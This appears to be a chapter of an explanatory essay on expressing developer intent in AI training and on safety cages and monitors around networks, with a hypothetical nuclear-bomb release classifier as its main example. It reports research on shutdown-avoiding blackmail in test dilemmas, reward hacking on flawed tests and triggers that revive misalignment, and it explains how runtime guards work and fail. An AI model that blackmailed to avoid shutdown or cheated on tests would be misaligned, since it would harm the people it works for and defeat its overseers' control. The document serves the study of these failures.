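The permission can also trigger misaligned answers after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tested it with harmless ones. The instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misaligned answers back, although it had no such effect on the original model. In a milder experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. Given that instruction again with the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers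 reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may work as a longer statement of purpose, because it explains each wrong answer as something the user wanted.

### Training on a written description of good behaviour

A prompt has room for a sentence or two about purpose. Anthropic has also written a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on this constitution changed the model's behaviour.

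Their main test was a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent in a company and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. An earlier version of Claude often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had a model write many articles about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. They added these to the training of a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss such dilemmas and the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further training with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

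Another of their experiments compares examples of good conduct with examples that also contain reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. Its average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used answers in which the assistant made the same good choices but also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that training on reasons can carry over to new cases better than training on actions alone. However, the answers were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stated purpose the way the teaching requests did.

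In the training data that generalised best, users faced ethical problems and the assistant advised them, but the assistant never faced a dilemma itself. The model did as well on the test with 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this material as with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it behaved better on a broader set of checks. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the constitution, although rewriting could also improve an answer in other ways.

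Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They also admit that they can't fully explain why the methods work, including why articles about the constitution have more effect than conversations with the same content.

*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* provides some further evidence. It describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash from a short list of desired traits, which then appeared in situations unlike those in the training data. The project followed work by Chloe Li and her colleagues, who first trained a model on documents that linked a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values. When they then trained the model to have that taste, it also acquired the values. Nothing in the second stage of training mentioned America, so the documents determined how the model generalised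 from it.

### Documents that changed only what the model said

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to do the same for reward hacking, testing whether documents could replace the permission that Anthropic gave in a prompt. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests, and is therefore compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating when shown examples.

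The researchers then gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat, and it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or about 0.008. The same idea given as a prompt, which permitted the model to cheat during this training, prevented the misalignment.

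Another set of documents worked as intended. It described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After learning to cheat, the model appealed to consequences significantly more often in its reasons. Neither the documents nor the training in cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character found throughout a model's original training text. They call this distinction a simplification, and their evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks. A larger or more carefully written collection of documents might be better at breaking old associations.

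This result matters for safety arguments because an inspector who questioned the model before the second stage of training would have concluded that the developers' purpose had reached it. The model's answers would have been consistent and resistant to challenge, but they would not have predicted what it learned next.

OpenAI found that another kind of document had little lasting effect. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), it trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on 230,000 about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In realistic conversations the first two usually did equally well, and in agent tasks all three were about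 the same on average. On one test of concern for human welfare, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. The documents were fictional scenarios, not a statement of the developers' intentions, so the findings don't directly contradict Anthropic's result. But they show that the effect of a clear message in the training text can fade, or be the opposite of what the message would suggest.

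Adding documents to good examples doesn't always help either. Jose and Stastny mention a study in which Khursheed and colleagues trained models on conversations based on a constitution. When they added documents, alignment did not improve, and the models became more prone to misbehave under particular conditions.

### From a measured effect to a prediction

At least some of what developers write about their purpose changes the finished model. The teaching requests are the strongest evidence, because the answers were the same in both datasets. Stated intent can affect a language model more directly than it can affect a weaklink. A note on a drawing saying that a capacitor must fail first can influence the people who build it, but it has no effect on the metal. A note in the training text can change the weights and make the intended result more likely, so it can count as evidence.

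A safety argument also needs an estimate of how much the likelihood increases for a model and a purpose that nobody has tried yet. The best general rule so far comes from Wichers and colleagues, who found that an instruction usually works better in training if it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined, though a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The rule did not help in the fifth case, because none of the instructions produced any cheating in the untrained model, yet some still worked.

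Even the same training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that tends to make a model identify as Hitler, using an instruction meant to prevent this. Only the random seed differed between the copies. The instruction failed in one copy. When the researchers gave the other nine the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of their answers. Developers therefore can't test one model and assume the next will behave the same way, as engineers can with samples of an alloy. They have to test each model after training it.

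A written purpose can serve as the standard for those tests. OpenAI has checked its models against the Model Spec, its published description of intended behaviour. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the increase is due to changes made to the document after the older models were trained.

But such tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. The standard test for emergent misalignment collects 100 answers to each of eight questions. If all 800 answers were good, the developers could be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on those questions was below 0.4% (0.05 ≈ 0.9963⁸⁰⁰). The GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching requests nearly passed this test, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the same questions came from someone preparing a class.

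## Placing the intent in the system around the network

Developers can't yet predict how well a purpose written into the training text will carry over to new situations. One response is to base the safety claim on the equipment around the network instead of on the network itself. People designed that equipment, so its parts have stated purposes and known reasons for working.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". They say engineers must know how a critical system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. Nobody knows this about a large trained network, and they consider aligning such opaque systems intractable. They would treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*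 (2024), they recommend guarding the network with several layers of simpler systems.

*GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In this architecture, an unverified high-performance controller runs the system until the system nears the edge of a safe region. A decision module then switches to a simpler, verified controller.

### The safety cage

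European space engineers call their version a safety cage. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written by a working group of ECSS, the body that sets European space standards, explains how to build one. Engineers first list the ways the network's output could be wrong and how each error would affect the spacecraft. They then define safety invariants, which are limits within which the spacecraft can still avoid a catastrophe. For each invariant, they write rules that trigger an intervention before the spacecraft goes too far beyond the limit. An intervention either prevents a change (an inhibition) or forces one (an action).

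The simplest example in the handbook is a network that controls the pressure in propulsion pipes. If the network commands more pressure than the pipes can take, the cage blocks the command. The safety argument then depends on the strength of the pipes and a comparison between two numbers, not on the network's weights.

A harder case is a Moon lander that uses a network's estimate of its distance to the surface to decide when to fire its engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, and firing too late causes a crash. The handbook suggests running a conventional algorithm alongside the network and checking whether the incoming data resemble the training data. If the two estimates disagree, a rule decides which one to use. Another version gives the conventional estimate more weight as the lander descends, because that estimate is more robust, though less precise. This cage needs its own way of measuring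 distance, so the quality of that measurement limits how well the cage works.

The handbook advises engineers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." The European rules for classifying software support this advice. Software falls into category A, the most critical, if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else would compensate. Adding a suitable cage moves the network down to category B, but any software in the cage that compensates for the network's failure is then in category A. The handbook doesn't cover machine learning in category A, so engineers following it would have to build the cage from conventional software or hardware.

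Engineers can also use the cage in training by adding a penalty to the loss function when the network's outputs approach the limits. This is another way to put intent into the loss function, but the safety claim doesn't depend on the network learning it. If the training fails, the cage just has to intervene more often.

A cage can be so tight that it prevents the network from doing useful work, or so loose that it lets dangerous outputs through. Switching to the backup can also take the spacecraft through other unsafe states. ECSS expects that better verification methods will eventually make it possible to remove the cage from some functions.

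### Adelard's templates

Adelard wrote a set of reusable templates for safety arguments for the defence laboratory Dstl (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The set includes one for a monitor, which does much the same job as a safety cage, and one for a sensor that uses machine learning. Each template sets out the claims an engineer must support and lists "defeaters", reasons the claims might be wrong.

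In the monitor template, the engineer claims that the sensor performs to a stated level, that guards detect when it leaves its permitted region, and that a recovery action brings it back. The engineer must also show that these claims together establish the safety property. There are three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as fog. A health guard checks for signs of trouble in the network itself, for example by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the output changes. A behaviour guard checks the inputs and outputs against fixed limits.

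A monitor is feasible only if engineers can define a safe and useful region in terms that are easier to assure than the network, and can detect departures from that region in time to recover. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need higher assurance than the sensor. One of their defeaters is a common cause of failure, such as faulty data that a guard and the sensor both depend on.

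In the sensor template, evidence about the algorithm, the data and the training process gives engineers an initial degree of confidence, which they then update with results from real and simulated trials. Bloomfield and colleagues think this evidence might support claims such as 60% confidence that a system correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. Claims this modest can be useful when a guard deals with the remaining errors, but they are far from meeting a limit of one in a million.

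### A hypothetical release classifier

The following case is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. Designers want a bomb to detect when its crew has released it for use. A small network reads ten seconds of data from motion sensors inside the bomb and outputs p, the probability that the crew has done so. In this first version, the bomb arms and fires if p is above a threshold, and nothing else prevents a detonation.

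The developers can express their intent in all of the ways described so far. For the loss function, they give each record x a label y, which is 1 if the crew released the bomb for use and 0 otherwise. They then minimise

L = −(1/n) × Σ [y × log p(x) + w × (1 − y) × log(1 − p(x))]

where n is the number of records and w is the extra weight on false alarms. With w = 1,000, wrongly reporting a release costs 1,000 times as much as missing one. A network that always knew what the crew had decided would have a loss of 0, so the formula states the intent correctly.

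Following the York method, the developers also write data requirements:

- Relevance: the sensors must be in the same position as in bombs in service.
- Completeness: the records must cover loading, road transport, turbulence, hard landings and moments of weightlessness in flight, as well as drops from every permitted height and speed.
- Accuracy: the labels must come from the crew's log, not from somebody's interpretation of the motion.
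- Balance: there must be 5,000 practice drops of inert bombs, in which the crew follows the procedure for real use, and 95,000 records of everything else.

Their training argument is as follows.

1. A network that couldn't recognise an intended release would make many mistakes on records like these.
2. The logs confirm that the planned training took place.
3. The finished network makes no mistakes on 20,000 similar records kept out of training.

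Conclusion: the network recognises intended releases.

The first premise is false, because a network that only recognised free fall, meaning any fall from an aircraft, would also make no mistakes.

| Situation | In free fall | Intentionally released for use | In the training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, transport and flight | No | No | Yes |
| Practice drop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft breaks up and the bomb falls out | Yes | No | No |

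The two rules disagree only in an accident like the one at Goldsboro, where a network that had learned to recognise free fall would let the bomb arm. The careful data requirements don't prevent this, because the records of weightlessness in flight train the network to distinguish a falling bomb from one that is still attached, which makes it a better detector of free fall.

Adelard's guards might not catch the error either, because the network would be doing the wrong task well. The motion would resemble the practice drops, so it wouldn't trigger an environment guard. Small changes to the input would probably leave the answer the same, and the output would be within its normal range.

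### Why more motion data cannot settle the question

Every additional practice drop fits both rules equally well, so even a million more would not change the odds between them. In the CoinRun game, researchers greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in some training levels. That worked because the agent could observe the coin. The release classifier has no access to the crew's decision, and an accidental drop can produce the same motion as an intended one.

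Suppose the developers add 500 simulated accidents in which the bomb moves exactly as it does in the 5,000 practice drops. The network receives the same inputs with different labels, so it has to give the same output for both. The loss on these records is lowest when

p = 5,000 / (5,000 + 500 × w)

With w = 1, p is about 0.91 for every fall, and with w = 1,000 it is about 0.01. Changing the weight or the threshold can make the bomb arm in all of these falls or in none of them, but it can't separate the accidents from the intended releases.

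Some real accidents would look different from an intended release. At Goldsboro, the weapons bay twisted before the bomb came loose, and a network might learn to treat such twisting as a warning. But a pilot under attack might also manoeuvre violently before an intended release, and a faulty release mechanism could drop a bomb in smooth flight.

Suppose the network rejects half of all accidents because they involve motion that never occurs in intended use, and the other half are indistinguishable from intended releases. If the network accepts 99% of intended releases, it will also accept 99% of the indistinguishable accidents, or 49.5% of all accidents. The American limit is one premature detonation in a million accidents, so only about one accident in a million could be indistinguishable from an intended release. Nobody could show that the fraction is this small without knowing what all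 the possible accidents look like.

A crew might also jettison a bomb to save a damaged aircraft. The release would be deliberate and might look exactly like an attack, although the crew wouldn't want an explosion.

A different kind of sensor would help in some of these cases. Donnell mentions a possible device that would prevent detonation unless the weapon is in the correct place. A bomb with this device wouldn't have detonated in North Carolina. But an aircraft can crash near its target, and the location doesn't show whether anyone has decided to use the weapon.

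### A separate signal of human intent

The missing information is in the crew's decision, so the bomb needs a way to receive it. The unique signal, a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce, does this. In a second version of the design, the network stays, but two stronglinks now block the firing energy until each receives its signal. The network never has access to the patterns and has no other way to open the stronglinks. For a detonation in an accident, both stronglinks must fail and the network must accept the fall:

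P(detonation) ≤ P(both stronglinks fail) × P(network accepts, given that they fail)

If the stronglinks fail independently, each in at most one accident in a thousand, the first factor is at most one in a million. The second can't be more than 1, so the design meets the limit even if the network accepts every accidental fall.

The developers could instead give the signal to the network as another input. Because the signal and the fall would occur together in every practice drop, the network could learn to ignore the signal. The developers could add falls without a signal to the training data, but the safety claim would again depend on what the weights had learned. With a stronglink, the claim depends on a mechanism that engineers can inspect.

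The network is still useful, because the bomb also has to work when the president has authorised its use. The network can keep arming from continuing until the bomb has left the aircraft, as the pressure switches and timer did in older designs. Once the crew has sent the signal, free fall is good evidence that the bomb has been released. Training and testing are also adequate support for this job. If the network detects the release in each of 299 practice drops, the developers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of releases (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

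| Step in the argument | Supported mainly by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has decided to use the weapon | Surrounding design | The unique signal |
| Without that decision, firing energy stays out | Surrounding design | The stronglinks |
| In a fire, the weapon stops working before its barrier fails | Surrounding design | The weaklink's melting temperature |
| The network can't open or bypass a stronglink | Surrounding design | The layout of the parts, and inspection |
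| The network doesn't report a fall during ordinary handling | Training | Handling records and tests |
| The network detects the fall after an authorised release | Training | Practice drops and tests |

The last row concerns reliability rather than safety. The row on ordinary handling describes extra protection that the accident calculation doesn't count. If designers used the network as the third safety subsystem that American weapons need in normal environments, with a failure probability below one in a thousand over the weapon's lifetime, its training would become part of the safety claim. Verifying that figure directly with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 lifetimes' worth of representative handling without a failure.

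### When the checker needs a network too

This approach works well for the bomb because the check is much simpler than the network's task. A stronglink only has to compare a sequence of events with a fixed pattern. The bomb also has an easy safe state, which is to do nothing.

Perception is different because a guard that checks whether a car's network has missed a pedestrian must find the pedestrian itself. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is difficult without AI, so the guard may also need a network. They ask for AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. But using such a checker would still require showing that a network is reliable, which the guard was meant to make unnecessary.

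A second network can still reduce errors if it makes different mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors that use different cameras and each miss 15% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). If they always miss the same vehicles, the figure stays at 15%. Two networks trained on data without wheelchair users might both fail to detect one, even if their cameras are very different. *GURU* reports a similar concern from nuclear power plants, where the dominant common-cause problem found in digital control systems is software faults shared by identical copies.

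Simple checkers can avoid this problem, but they restrict what the system can do. In *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on autonomous systems, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting monitors use the learned components' outputs, which designers usually forbid, and derive conditions under which this preserves the safety guarantee. This could make monitors more useful, but engineers would have to show that a real system meets the conditions.

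General-purpose AI is harder still. A language model can write software, answer customers and do research, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is not easy to specify a correct result for such work or to check for one. Conventional software can sometimes check a solution that only AI could find, but they expect that checking many other tasks will require more AI. An agent that acts on its own might also look for ways around a guard, which the release classifier cannot do.

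*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes the more moderate position that runtime checks complement design, testing and verification. Evidence about the network still matters here, because engineers use the failures they find in testing to set the monitor's thresholds.

### When the output is advice

The surrounding design offers less protection when the network's output is advice to a person. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a range of possible nuclear uses. Letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons is at one end. Lin considers this absurd, and no serious proposal recommends it. Auto-complete in the word processors that military staff use to write reports is at the other end and is uncontroversial. The uses in between include predicting when parts will need replacing, planning a cruise missile's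 route, combining data from warning sensors and suggesting courses of action to commanders.

Some of Lin's criteria for less risky uses resemble the principles behind a safety cage. He says the rest of the system should work without the AI, and an independent mechanism should be able to prevent the worst consequences of a failure. He also prefers uses with low stakes, a clear right answer and enough time for people to review the output. Predictive maintenance does well by these standards, since Lin expects its errors to cause only minor inconvenience.

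This approach works badly for early warning. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. It would face the same problem as the release classifier, because "an attack is under way" and "the data look like an attack" would fit the sensor readings equally well. Someone had to check information other than the sensor readings to discover that the warning was false.

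However, early warning has no equivalent of a stronglink. The system's output is a recommendation, and the national leader who receives it is supposed to act as the check. Lin warns that people often defer too much to computers, a tendency called automation bias. If everything the leader knows comes from the AI system, the leader has no independent way to judge its advice.

Suppose such a system gives a false warning on one day in a thousand, and the leader independently recognises 99% of these as false. The probability of a mistaken decision is then one in 100,000 per day. If the leader always believes the system, the probability is one in a thousand, the same as if no human were involved. Blocking every doubtful warning is also unsafe, because one might be real.

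Designers can still change what happens after a mistaken warning. A country may plan to launch its land-based missiles on warning because an attack could destroy them in their silos. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would have less reason to act before the first explosion. He doesn't say whether any country should give them up, but doing so would reduce the danger from a false warning without changing the network.
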